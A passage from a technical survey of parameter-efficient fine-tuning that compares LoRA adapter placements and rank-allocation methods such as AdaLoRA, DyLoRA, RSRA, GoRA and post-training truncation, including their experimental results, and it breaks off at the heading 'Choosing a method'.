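A small adapter can badly damage a model's reasoning when trained on some kinds of data, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results might suggest that any small adapter is safe. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models that had learned mathematics through RL on eight commonsense question sets, one at a time. With ordinary LoRA, the average mathematics score fell from 63.8% to 8.3% for the 3B model and from 80.1% to 9.4% for the 1.5B model. Training on tool use did much less damage, leaving 58.2% and 75.0%. The training data can therefore matter more than the adapter's low rank.

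Their remedy restricts the direction of the change. They run the model on reasoning problems, record the inputs to each matrix, and find the main directions, which together hold 99% of the inputs' squared length. The adapter may respond only to the remaining directions:

ΔW = B C Nᵀ

The columns of N span the remaining directions and stay fixed while training adjusts B and C. For a typical reasoning input x, Nᵀx is close to zero, so ΔW·x is too, and the matrix's output barely changes. In the sampled layers of the 3B model, an average of 34% of the input directions remained available for q, k and v, and 45% for down.

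Fang and colleagues then varied the placement, always with this restriction:

| Adapted matrices | New tasks, 3B | Mathematics, 3B | New tasks, 1.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, k, v | 66.3% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| q, k, v, up | 84.9% | 63.5% | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| up, down | 84.8% | 63.3% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| q, k, v, up, down | 85.4% | 63.4% | 81.2% | 79.5% |

Math scores stayed within a point of their starting level wherever the adapters were placed. This was due to the restriction, since ordinary LoRA lost most of the same ability. Placement affected only how well the models learned the new tasks, and adapters on q, k and v alone did much worse. However, at equal rank in the 3B model, those adapters have about a quarter as many trainable parameters as the up and down adapters, so this is not a fair test of adapting attention.

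Xue and Mirzasoleiman had some success with a similar idea for refusals. After training rank-4 safety adapters on the 14B model, they removed the part of each weight change that lay along the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original matrix. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up what was left. The best result beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, but the coding results were mixed. Fang's method may be a better fit because it measures the inputs that occur during reasoning, which do not necessarily use a matrix's strongest directions.

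### How much learning each point of damage buys

Another way to judge a placement is to divide what the model learned by what it lost. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to new facts in 4-bit models, where each stored value stands for a small interval of possible weights. Training could move a weight only within its interval. The paper measured the stored information in bits, and the damage as the rise in perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The figures are for Qwen3-1.7B and invented facts.

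| Trained matrices | Facts recalled | Rise in perplexity | Bits stored per point of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate and up | 32.1% | 4.2 | 911 |
| Attention | 25.3% | 4.3 | 705 |
| All MLP matrices | 43.7% | 8.7 | 594 |
| MLP, layers 19–27 | 13.5% | 6.6 | 243 |
| down | 8.9% | 5.0 | 210 |

The ratio may favor small updates, since damage does not necessarily grow in proportion to learning. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because their damage is almost equal, and in that comparison the gate and up projections stored more. The down projection was a poor choice, as it was in the refusal experiments.

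MLP updates confined to layers 0–8 or 9–18 gave about 6% recall of the facts, no better than guessing. Only updates to the late layers produced measurable learning on their own. The middle layers suited refusal but did not work for storing facts in this setting, so the best depth probably depends on what the adapter is trained to do.

Attention looked better on a second set of 291 real facts, where training it alone did much less damage for a modest loss of recall. It gave 79.8% recall and a LAMBADA perplexity of 32.0, compared with 90.0% and 36.4 for the MLP and 94.6% and 45.0 for all matrices. However, the attention-only model correctly answered only 1.4% of questions that required combining two learned facts, against 13.2% for the MLP. Liu and colleagues did not train refusals, and LAMBADA doesn't test reasoning. But a refusal adapter may not need to combine facts, so attention-only placement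 is worth testing despite its weak results elsewhere.

### Choosing a placement

For refusal training by SFT on a reasoning model, rank-1 adapters on the up projection in every layer are a good first choice. The middle third of the layers is worth trying next, and rank-1 adapters on the whole MLP are useful for comparison. An attention-only run would also be useful because the published tests don't include one. In the 14B model, rank-1 adapters on all four attention matrices (1.6 million parameters) are close in size to rank-2 adapters on the up projection (1.8 million).

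The comparison should follow these rules:

- Tune the learning rate for each placement, and compare reasoning scores between checkpoints that are equally safe. Otherwise a placement can appear to preserve reasoning simply because it has learned less.
- Choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its scores on another.
- Count refusals of harmless questions separately from wrong answers, and include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
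- Repeat the best two placements with several seeds. If they differ by only a question or two on AIME, the smaller adapter is the better choice.

If every placement tested degrades reasoning too much, restricting the adapter to directions that reasoning inputs rarely use is more promising than testing more placements.

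## AdaLoRA: moving rank between matrices during training

Every placement discussed so far gave all the adapted matrices the same rank. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets the ranks during training. Each matrix starts with somewhat more rank than it needs, and the method repeatedly removes the directions that are least useful across the whole model, so some matrices end with a higher rank than others. Much of the later work on setting ranks builds on AdaLoRA or tries to improve on it.

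The idea came from a test on DeBERTaV3-base, a 12-layer model with 184 million parameters that reads a whole text at once and is mostly used for classification. Its MLP has two matrices, up and down, and no gate. Zhang and colleagues placed about 0.28 million adapter parameters on one module type at a time and trained them on MNLI (MultiNLI, the sentence-inference test from the LoRA paper). The ranks below follow from the model's widths of 768 and 3,072.

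| Adapted matrix, all layers | Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| q | 15 | 88.58% |
| k | 15 | 88.98% |
| v | 15 | 89.36% |
| o | 15 | 89.28% |
| up | 6 | 89.91% |
| down | 6 | 89.99% |

The MLP matrices did best despite their lower rank. Depth mattered much more. Adapting all the matrices in three layers, with about the same number of parameters each time, gave an accuracy of 77.87% for layers 1–3, 85.82% for layers 4–6, 88.15% for layers 7–9 and 88.60% for layers 10–12. Zhang and colleagues concluded that uniform rank puts too many parameters in matrices where they help little.

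### Splitting an adapter into removable directions

AdaLoRA replaces LoRA's product BA with three factors:

W′ = W + PΛQ

P has r columns, Q has r rows, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with r entries λ₁ to λ_r. (The method also keeps LoRA's α/r factor, left out here.) Writing p_i for a column of P and q_i for a row of Q, set upright as a column vector, the weight change is

ΔW = Σ_i λ_i p_i q_iᵀ

Zhang and colleagues call each set of p_i, λ_i and q_i a triplet. A triplet works like one term of a LoRA adapter, but with a separate strength λ_i. The adapter's rank is the number of triplets with nonzero λ_i.

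The form imitates a singular value decomposition, in which the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Computing a true decomposition of every ΔW throughout training would be too slow. AdaLoRA instead adds a penalty to the loss for each adapted matrix, multiplied by a constant γ between 0.1 and 0.5:

R(P, Q) = ‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²

Both terms are zero when the directions are exactly perpendicular and of length 1. Removing a triplet then changes the delta by exactly |λ_i| and leaves the other directions unchanged. Without the penalty, a triplet with a small λ_i could still have a large effect because p_i or q_i was long. In a run on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment, both terms fell to about 0.001 early in training.

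P and Q start with random values and Λ starts at zero, so the initial weight change is zero, as in LoRA. To remove a triplet later, AdaLoRA sets λ_i back to zero but keeps p_i and q_i. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the gradient for λ_i is

∂L/∂λ_i = p_iᵀ G q_i

This doesn't depend on λ_i, so the next update can move λ_i away from zero and the direction can return. In ordinary LoRA, removing a term means zeroing a column of B and the matching row of A. Neither then receives a gradient, so the term is lost permanently. LoRA can't start with both matrices at zero for the same reason.

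### Scoring the triplets

AdaLoRA scores each triplet by its estimated effect on the loss. For a single trainable number w, the sensitivity is

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. It varies a lot between batches, so AdaLoRA borrows two running averages from *PLATON* (2022), a pruning method by some of the same researchers:

Ī_t = β₁ Ī_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) I_t

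U_t = β₂ U_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) |I_t − Ī_t|

s_t = Ī_t · U_t

Ī is the smoothed sensitivity, and U measures how much the sensitivity fluctuates. Both β values are 0.85, so the influence of a batch halves about every four steps. Suppose w = 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, which gives I = 0.10. If the previous averages were Ī = 0.060 and U = 0.020, the new ones are 0.066 and about 0.022, and the score s is about 0.0015.

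The score of the whole triplet adds the score of λ_i to the average scores of the entries in its two vectors:

S_i = s(λ_i) + (1/d_out) Σ_j s(P_ji) + (1/d_in) Σ_j s(Q_ij)

Taking averages instead of sums prevents a triplet from ranking higher just because its vectors have more entries, but it probably also makes the ranking depend mostly on the sensitivity of λ_i. Ignoring the penalty, the products w · ∂L/∂w for all the entries of p_i add up to exactly λ_i · ∂L/∂λ_i, and the same is true for q_i. Dividing by 768 or 3,072 therefore usually makes the vector terms far smaller than the term for λ_i, unless positive and negative products cancel almost completely.

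Multiplying by U follows the reasoning in *PLATON* that a weight with a low but uncertain score may turn out to be crucial, so it should be kept longer. But if a weight's sensitivity were high and perfectly steady, U would shrink to zero and so would the score. This extreme case should be rare, because real sensitivities fluctuate from batch to batch, usually by more when they are larger.

### One ranking for the whole model

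At each pruning step, AdaLoRA ranks the triplets from all the matrices together, with no quota for any matrix. It keeps the highest-scoring triplets and sets the λ of the rest to zero.

AdaLoRA adapts 72 matrices in DeBERTaV3-base, six in each of 12 layers. For a final budget of 144 triplets, an average rank of 2, training starts with 1.5 times as many, which is 216 triplets or rank 3 in every matrix. (An appendix lists a starting rank of 4 for this budget, which would be 288 triplets.) The example below uses invented numbers for two of these matrices and keeps four of their six triplets.

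| Triplet | Size of λ | Score | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, 1 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 3 | Kept |
| v, 2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5 | Masked |
| v, 3 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 6 | Masked |
| up, 1 | 0.35 | 9.0 | 1 | Kept |
| up, 2 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 2 | Kept |
| up, 3 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 4 | Kept |

The value matrix ends with rank 1 and the up matrix with rank 3. Scoring triplets by the size of λ alone would have left both with rank 2. AdaLoRA only removes triplets or brings them back, so a matrix can't exceed its starting rank, which is 3 for the up matrix.

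### The budget schedule

The total number of triplets, b(t), stays at its starting value b₀ for the first t_i steps, falls to the final value b_T, and then stays there for the last t_f of the run's T steps. During the reduction it follows a cubic curve:

b(t) = b_T + (b₀ − b_T) · (1 − (t − t_i) / (T − t_i − t_f))³

The paper's appendix also subtracts t_f in the numerator. This must be a misprint, because it would make the budget jump to nearly eight times its starting value at the first reduction step on MNLI.

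The MNLI run lasted about 86,000 steps, with t_i = 8,000 and t_f = 50,000. With 216 triplets at the start, the budget would be 174 at step 15,000, 153 at step 22,000 and 144 from step 36,000 on. Most of the pruning therefore happens early in the reduction, and the model trains with its final ranks for more than half of the run. AdaLoRA pruned every 100 steps on this dataset, which gave masked triplets time to grow back before the next ranking. It pruned at every step on two of the smaller datasets.

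Hugging Face's *AdaLoRA* page for the PEFT library says the initial phase lets the adapters learn something before the method starts reducing their ranks. PEFT's defaults are a starting rank of 12, a final average rank of 8 and β values of 0.85. The default lengths of the initial and final phases are both zero, so the user has to set them, along with the total number of steps. The training loop also has to call the allocation function at every step, after computing the gradients and before clearing them. A custom loop that omits this call leaves every adapter at its starting rank.

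### Rank budgets and parameter budgets

Zhang and colleagues define the budget as the total rank, but equal total ranks can mean different numbers of parameters. In DeBERTaV3-base, a triplet in an attention matrix has 768 + 768 = 1,536 parameters, and one in an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840, not counting λ. In the invented example, the four triplets AdaLoRA kept have 13,056 parameters, while two triplets in each matrix would have 10,752.

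With a final budget of 144 and a maximum rank of 3 per matrix, the adapter could have from 0.22 million parameters, if all the triplets were in attention, to 0.39 million, if the MLP matrices kept all of theirs. The ranking doesn't depend on parameter count, so an MLP triplet that scores slightly higher than an attention triplet will displace it, although it uses two and a half times as many parameters. The difference is larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where a unit of rank takes 3.6 times as many parameters in an MLP matrix as in k or v.

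Someone with a fixed parameter budget could divide each triplet's score by its parameter count before ranking, or adjust the total rank afterward until the adapter fits the budget. Otherwise, a comparison with uniform rank may partly reflect a difference in adapter size.

That problem does not affect the published comparison much. At an average rank of 2, Zhang and colleagues report 0.32 million parameters for AdaLoRA and 0.33 million for LoRA. At an average rank of 8, the figures are 1.27 and 1.33 million. AdaLoRA's final adapters are slightly smaller than LoRA's, although they start training at 1.5 to 2 times their final size.

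AdaLoRA has fewer parameters than LoRA at the same total rank, so it must have given the MLP matrices less than an equal share of that rank. At the smaller budget, a count of 0.32 million parameters means that 41 to 45 of the 144 triplets were in the MLP, compared with 48 under uniform rank.

### Results

The main test was GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, mostly classification. The averages cover eight tasks, and Zhang and colleagues say each score is the mean of five runs with different seeds.

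| Method | Parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.33M | 88.15 |
| AdaLoRA, average rank 2 | 0.32M | 88.86 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.33M | 88.34 |
| AdaLoRA, average rank 8 | 1.27M | 89.31 |
| Full fine-tuning | 184M | 88.09 |

The LoRA baseline had adapters on all six module types. It averaged about 0.8 points more than the older practice of adapting only two attention matrices with the same number of parameters. AdaLoRA gained a further 0.7 to 1.0 points, so adapting all six module types helped about as much as switching from LoRA to AdaLoRA.

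More than half of that gain comes from two tasks with little training data. The score on RTE, a task like MNLI but with only 2,500 training examples, rose by 1.8 points at the smaller budget and 2.9 at the larger one, or about five and eight more correct answers out of 276. The score on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, rose by 1.3 and 1.6 points. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 points.

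AdaLoRA's advantage in these results must come from how training proceeds, not from higher capacity in the important matrices. No matrix in the smaller AdaLoRA adapter could have a rank above 4. The rank-8 LoRA adapter could therefore have represented any weight change that this adapter learned, yet it scored half a point lower. Quadrupling LoRA's rank added only 0.2 points, so rank was hardly limiting performance on these tasks. Pruning may reduce overfitting, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, which would fit the larger gains on small datasets.

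Tuning may also have contributed. The highest learning rate in the stated search range was 10⁻³, but AdaLoRA used 1.2 × 10⁻³ on RTE and QNLI and 2.2 × 10⁻³ on STS-B. If LoRA's learning rates stayed within that range, AdaLoRA was tuned more thoroughly.

The noise is also hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues state that all the gains are statistically significant, but the GLUE table gives no spread between seeds. Eleven of its twelve scores on MRPC, a paraphrase test, correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 408. Means of five runs would rarely do that, so these entries may be medians or single runs. An appendix also gives the rank-2 LoRA adapter a score of 90.44 on MRPC, the same as AdaLoRA's, whereas the main table gives it 89.71.

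On question answering and summarization, AdaLoRA usually beat LoRA too. With the smallest adapters on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, AdaLoRA had an F1 score of 88.7 and LoRA had 87.5. But LoRA's score fell to 86.7 when its rank doubled from 1 to 2, which suggests that differences of about a point can arise by chance or from tuning.

Zhang and colleagues write that the improvement is largest at low budgets, but this is true of only some tasks. When BART-large summarized news articles from the XSum dataset, the gain in ROUGE-2 (overlap in word pairs with a reference summary) was 0.3 points for the smallest adapters and 0.7 for the largest. The GLUE gain also grew with the budget.

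An epoch with AdaLoRA took about 11% longer than with LoRA on MNLI and 16–18% longer on a second dataset, while memory use was almost the same.

### Separating the new form from the allocation

AdaLoRA differs from LoRA in its three-factor form and its pruning. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues trained the form PΛQ, with its penalty, at a fixed uniform rank. They also tested LoRA with the penalty and AdaLoRA without it. The table gives accuracy at average ranks of 2 and 8.

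| Method | SST-2, rank 2 | SST-2, rank 8 | MNLI, rank 2 | MNLI, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 94.95 | 94.95 | 90.34 | 90.57 |
| LoRA with penalty | 94.61 | 94.61 | 90.30 | 90.66 |
| PΛQ, uniform rank | 95.18 | 95.53 | 90.25 | 90.62 |
| AdaLoRA without penalty | 95.10 | 95.10 | 90.34 | 90.43 |
| AdaLoRA | 95.80 | 96.10 | 90.68 | 90.77 |

On SST-2, the new form alone accounts for about a quarter of the improvement at rank 2 and half at rank 8. On MNLI, it makes almost no difference. Adding the allocation step raises accuracy by about 0.6 points on SST-2, or about five of 872 sentences, and by 0.4 and 0.15 points on MNLI.

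The allocation seems to need the penalty. Without it, AdaLoRA did no better than LoRA on MNLI and only slightly better on SST-2. Pruning ordinary LoRA with the same score and schedule helped only a little. On average across SST-2, RTE and CoLA, pruned LoRA beat unpruned LoRA by 0.2 points at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 8, while AdaLoRA beat unpruned LoRA by 1.5 and 1.9.

But these experiments don't show that the benefit comes from distributing rank unevenly. AdaLoRA also trains extra directions at the start and then discards the worst ones, which the fixed-rank version doesn't do. A useful control would start every matrix at rank 3 and remove the lowest-scoring triplet from each, so that all end at rank 2. If that did as well as AdaLoRA, the benefit would come from selecting good directions within each matrix, and moving rank between matrices would be unnecessary.

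The choice of importance score mattered mainly on CoLA. Averaged over three tasks and three budgets, ranking by |λ| alone did 0.9 points worse than ranking by the full score, and so did ranking by sensitivity without the uncertainty term. CoLA accounts for at least two-thirds of each gap. On RTE, ranking without the uncertainty term came within 0.02 points of ranking by the full score.

### Where the rank ended up

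Zhang and colleagues published the final rank of every matrix after training on MNLI with a starting rank of 12 and an average final rank of 8:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 6.7 |
| k | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.8 |
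| v | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| o | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 8.8 |
| up | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 9.8 |
| down | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.3 |

The AdaLoRA paper summarizes the pattern as a preference for feed-forward (MLP) matrices and top layers, and describes it as consistent with its motivating test. The map only partly supports this. The up matrices have the highest average rank, but the down matrices have by far the lowest. Overall, the MLP matrices have an average rank of 7.0, compared with 8.5 for the attention matrices. The MLP gets 51% of the adapter parameters, down from 56% under uniform rank.

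The down matrix was the best to adapt alone, so its low rank here is surprising. The two results are compatible if the matrices can substitute for each other. A down adapter trained alone has to produce the whole change in behavior, but an up adapter trained alongside it may produce most of that change. The score measures how much the loss depends on a triplet while all the others are present, so it can underestimate the importance of redundant matrices, as an undo test can.

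Rank increases with depth, but only up to layer 9. Layers 8–11 make up a third of the model but have 45% of the total rank. The last layer has no more rank than the first, and the last layer's down matrix has none. Of the 72 matrices, 17 end at the maximum rank of 12. Some of these might have kept more directions if they had started with more.

Zhang and colleagues report similar distributions across budgets, tasks and models, but the map is a doubtful guide to adapting a current chat model. DeBERTaV3-base is a small encoder, trained here to choose among three labels. It does not generate text, its MLP has no gate, and it had not been through SFT, preference training or RL before the adapters were added. The effect of depth in particular may not carry over, since adapting the bottom layers gave the worst results in this encoder but the best in the *DiaBlo* experiments on Llama-3-8B.

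## DyLoRA and other ways to set ranks

AdaLoRA divides a rank budget among matrices during a single training run. Other methods choose the ranks before training or reduce them afterward. DyLoRA is often listed with these methods, but it aims to train one adapter that works at many ranks.

### How DyLoRA trains many ranks at once

The r terms that make up an ordinary LoRA adapter are in no particular order, so dropping some of them can ruin the result. Valipour, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DyLoRA*, make the earlier terms the more useful ones. Each training step works as follows:

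1. Sample a rank b between 1 and the maximum, usually with equal probabilities.
2. Take only the first b columns of B and the first b rows of A.
3. Compute the output with the factor α/b in place of α/r.
4. Update those rows and columns, and leave the rest alone.

Suppose the maximum rank is 8, α is 16, and the step samples b = 3 for a 768 by 768 weight matrix. The forward pass uses terms 1 to 3, which have 4,608 of the adapter's 12,288 parameters, and multiplies their sum by 16/3. Terms 4 to 8 add nothing to the output and get no gradient. The standard version then updates terms 1 to 3, while a "frozen" version updates only term 3 to protect what terms 1 and 2 learned at lower ranks.

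When all eight ranks are equally likely, term 1 is used in every step and term 8 in only one step out of eight on average. Term 1 is sometimes used alone, while term 8 is always used with the other seven. This pushes the most useful directions into the earliest terms.

DyLoRA takes its idea from nested dropout, an older method that sums the loss over all possible sizes. On CoLA, the grammar task, sampling one rank per step instead cut the time from 1,176 seconds to 646, but lowered the average score across ranks from 54.1 to 52.6.

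Valipour and colleagues tested DyLoRA on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter encoder, with adapters on q and v. The table gives averages over eight GLUE tasks.

| Rank used | LoRA trained at rank 8, then cut | DyLoRA | DyLoRA, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.90 | 84.22 | 82.86 |
| 2 | 66.45 | 84.97 | 82.73 |
| 4 | 80.00 | 85.53 | 84.10 |
| 8 | 85.27 | 85.44 | 84.35 |

The LoRA column is a weak baseline at low ranks because its terms were not ordered before the cut. An adapter trained at the low rank from the start is a fairer comparison. On four of the tasks, LoRA trained at rank 1 averaged 92.1 and DyLoRA used at rank 1 averaged 91.8, so DyLoRA's flexibility lowered the average by about 0.3 points.

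DyLoRA takes much less time than a search over ranks. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, one DyLoRA run took 408 seconds and one LoRA run took 400, so training LoRA separately at all eight ranks would take 3,200 seconds. DyLoRA's quality can be slightly lower, though. In a search up to rank 64, the best of seven LoRA runs scored 95.3% on SST-2, the film-review task, while one frozen DyLoRA run scored 94.4% at its best rank. On MRPC, DyLoRA got one more answer right than LoRA, out of 408.

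### Why DyLoRA does not allocate rank

Kumaravelu, Gupta and Srijith (2026) point out in *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* that DyLoRA gives every matrix the same rank. RoBERTa-base has 24 adapted matrices in this setup, so at a total rank of 72 each has rank 3, and the user can switch to rank 2 everywhere without retraining. AdaLoRA might give one matrix rank 8 and another rank 0, but it trains the adapter for only one total rank.

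DyLoRA would need two additions to vary the rank by layer. Training would have to sample a separate b for each matrix, so that the model is trained on mixed ranks. The user would also need a rule for choosing the final combination, because eight possible ranks in 24 matrices give about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, too many to test. The user could, for example, lower each matrix's rank by one in turn, measure the rise in validation loss, keep only the reduction with the smallest rise, and repeat.

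A simpler option is to fix a different maximum rank for each matrix before training and sample ranks below it. The lightweight version of SR-LoRA, described later, does this.

### Before training

Some methods calculate a rank for every matrix and then run ordinary LoRA. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *RSRA*, estimate how much a small change to each matrix would disturb the model's hidden states, the vectors that leave each layer. Their procedure needs no gradients:

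1. Run the base model on 256 examples of the task and record the hidden states.
2. For each layer l, calculate an effective rank e_l, which is high when the hidden states spread evenly over many directions.
3. Add a random rank-8 change to one matrix j, with 1% of that matrix's norm. Run the examples again, measure how far the distribution of the layer's hidden states moved (s_lj), and remove the change.
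4. Combine the two measurements into an importance score:

I_lj = (e_l / Σ_k e_k) · (s_lj / Σ_m s_lm)

5. Give each matrix a rank proportional to its score, rounded and kept between 2 and 128.

Effective rank alone determines how much rank each layer gets, and the sensitivities divide that amount among the layer's matrices. With seven matrices per layer and an average rank of 8, a typical layer has a total rank of 56. A layer whose effective rank is 25% above average would get 70, and a matrix with 30% of that layer's sensitivity would get rank 21.

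Liu and colleagues compared several methods on Mistral-7B, using eight commonsense tests:

| Method | Time to set ranks | Total time compared with LoRA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | | 69.99% |
| RSRA | 128 s | +9% | 70.86% |
| SR-LoRA | 279 s | +20% | 69.84% |
| GoRA | 242 s | +21% | 52.77% |
| AdaLoRA | During training | +39% | 67.80% |

RSRA beat LoRA by 0.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.9 points on GLUE. About 70% of the GLUE gain came from MRPC, where LoRA scored 68.4%. A model that always answers "paraphrase" gets the same score, so that LoRA run probably learned nothing.

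GoRA uses gradients instead. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GoRA*, average the full gradient G of each pretrained matrix W over some training batches and score the matrix by the mean of |W_ij · G_ij|. Each matrix then gets a share of the total budget in proportion to its score:

rank = budget · share / √(d_in + d_out)

The square root understates how many more parameters a unit of rank adds in a large matrix than in a small one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a unit of rank adds 2.25 times as many parameters in gate as in q, but the ratio in the formula is only 1.5.

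On grade-school math problems, GoRA beat LoRA by 5.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B. GoRA also starts B at values that imitate a gradient step and replaces α/r with α/√r, so the gain may not come from the ranks. The same changes may explain GoRA's very low score in the table. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, and it may not have suited GoRA's starting values.

SR-LoRA sets each adapter's rank to the stable rank of the pretrained matrix, so it needs neither gradients nor data to choose ranks. In *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2025) trained an image model on one, five or ten examples per class for three medical tasks. SR-LoRA's average score was 58.8, compared with 55.4 for LoRA and 56.3 for full fine-tuning. The calculated ranks can be well above the usual 8, so the lightweight version trains only a sampled part of each adapter at a time.

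### During training

*IncreLoRA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse of AdaLoRA, adding rank during training to the matrices with the highest importance scores. A matrix's starting rank therefore doesn't limit its final rank. But the adapter's matrices change shape during training, and the GoRA paper notes that this works poorly with FSDP and ZeRO, two common systems for splitting training across GPUs.

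Other methods use a penalty to decide which rank-one terms to remove. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, start from the objective

loss + λ Σ_i (‖b_i‖ · ‖a_i‖)^p

where b_i is a column of B, a_i is a row of A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They use p = 0.5. A power below 1 makes the penalty steep near zero, which favors removing one term completely over shrinking several.

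The usual optimizer trains the adapter without this penalty. At each pruning step, the method calculates where one more gradient step would take b_i and a_i. It then finds the shrinkage that best balances the penalty against the distance from those values, with a constant M weighting the distance. If this shrinks either vector to zero, the method removes the term. For two vectors of equal length s, it removes the term if s is below about 1.71 λ/M. The rule is therefore mostly a test of size, although the extra gradient step makes terms that are still growing more likely to be kept.

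The added work at a pruning step is one small numerical problem per term, plus averaging recent gradients. Xie and colleagues don't report training times. Their results cover four tasks per model, with a final total rank of half the starting one:

| Method | DeBERTaV3-base, average | Qwen2.5-7B, average |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 84.6 | 89.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 85.1 | 90.1 |
| Penalty method | 85.2 | 90.0 |

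The penalty method and AdaLoRA are practically tied, so the choice of pruning rule made little difference here.

Several related methods also remove terms during training:

- Ding, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Low-rank Adaptation of Pre-trained Language Models*, put a trainable gate on each term and drop the terms whose gates reach zero. They report beating other methods with 70% of the parameters and 70% of the training time.
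- Mao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, prune terms that contribute little to the norm of the weight change. Their method shares only its name with the DoRA variant used in the document-memorization experiments.
- *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) replaces importance scores with a hypothesis test on each term.

### After training

Kumaravelu and colleagues leave training unchanged and set the ranks afterward. They train a rank-16 adapter on every matrix, then compute the singular values of each adapter's update, BA. They pool these values across the model and keep the largest, up to a total rank budget that here averages 4 per matrix. A matrix with only small singular values can lose its adapter entirely.

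This needs no data and little computation. QR decompositions of the two thin matrices reduce the problem to a 16 by 16 matrix. For q in Llama-3.1-8B, this takes on the order of 2 million operations, compared with 69 billion for decomposing the full 4,096 by 4,096 product.

On GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base, the shortened adapters averaged 86.5%, compared with 85.6% for LoRA under the same rank budget. On grade-school math with Gemma-3-4B, the shortened adapters scored 78.2% and LoRA scored 77.5%. Nearly all the methods in the image tests used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, so some baselines may have done worse than they could have.

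The researchers also cut the same trained adapters to a uniform rank, which gave 86.0% on four GLUE tasks, compared with 87.8% when they used one threshold for the whole model. Because the training was identical, the comparison isolates the effect of distributing the remaining rank unevenly, although adapters with equal total rank may have different parameter counts.

Reducing an adapter's rank can accidentally change its strength. If the software multiplies BA by α/r, cutting r from 16 to 4 makes the remaining terms four times as large. The user can prevent this by adjusting α for each matrix so that α/r keeps its old value, or by building the old factor into the new matrices.

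### Do the methods agree on where rank should go?

Each rule makes a different assumption about which matrices need capacity.

| Method | Matrices that get more rank |
|---|---|
| GoRA | Those whose pretrained weights matter most to the loss |
| SR-LoRA | Those whose pretrained weights spread over many directions |
| RSRA | Those where a random change disturbs the hidden states most, in layers with varied hidden states |
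| IncreLoRA | Those with the highest importance scores during training |
| Penalty method | Those with many terms above a size cutoff |
| Truncation | Those where the finished adapter has many large singular values |

The first three rules rely on indirect evidence. A pretrained matrix can be vital to the model and still need no change for the new task. A random change can strongly disturb the hidden states without moving them in a useful direction. Truncation measures the change that training made, but assumes that larger directions matter more. Kumaravelu and colleagues tested this assumption by ranking directions using gradients from 50 batches instead of size, and accuracy was about the same.

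Liu and colleagues checked their scores by removing parts of trained adapters. Removing the 10% of matrices that RSRA had scored highest raised the loss most on all six tasks. But if those adapters used RSRA's ranks, the highest-scoring matrices also had the most parameters, which could explain part of the effect.

The rank maps are unlikely to agree closely. SR-LoRA's map depends only on the pretrained weights, so it is the same for every task, while the maps from GoRA and RSRA change with the data. Using 64 to 1,024 examples in RSRA instead of 256 gave maps with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the original, but this shows only that the procedure is repeatable.

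Parameter counts suggest that RSRA can give the MLP a larger share of the total rank than AdaLoRA does. RSRA's adapter for Mistral-7B on one task has 25.4 million parameters. If its average rank is exactly 8, the MLP matrices must hold about 64% of the total rank, compared with 43% under uniform rank. AdaLoRA's published map gives the MLP matrices less than an equal share. The comparison is rough because AdaLoRA's map comes from a small encoder and RSRA's minimum rank of 2 may have raised its average above 8.

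The exact allocation of ranks may not matter much. Liu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of minimum and maximum rank for RSRA on two sets of science questions, and accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points on each. The narrowest range, 4 to 16, which forces the most even allocation, gave the best result on the easier set and tied for second on the harder one.

### Choosing a method

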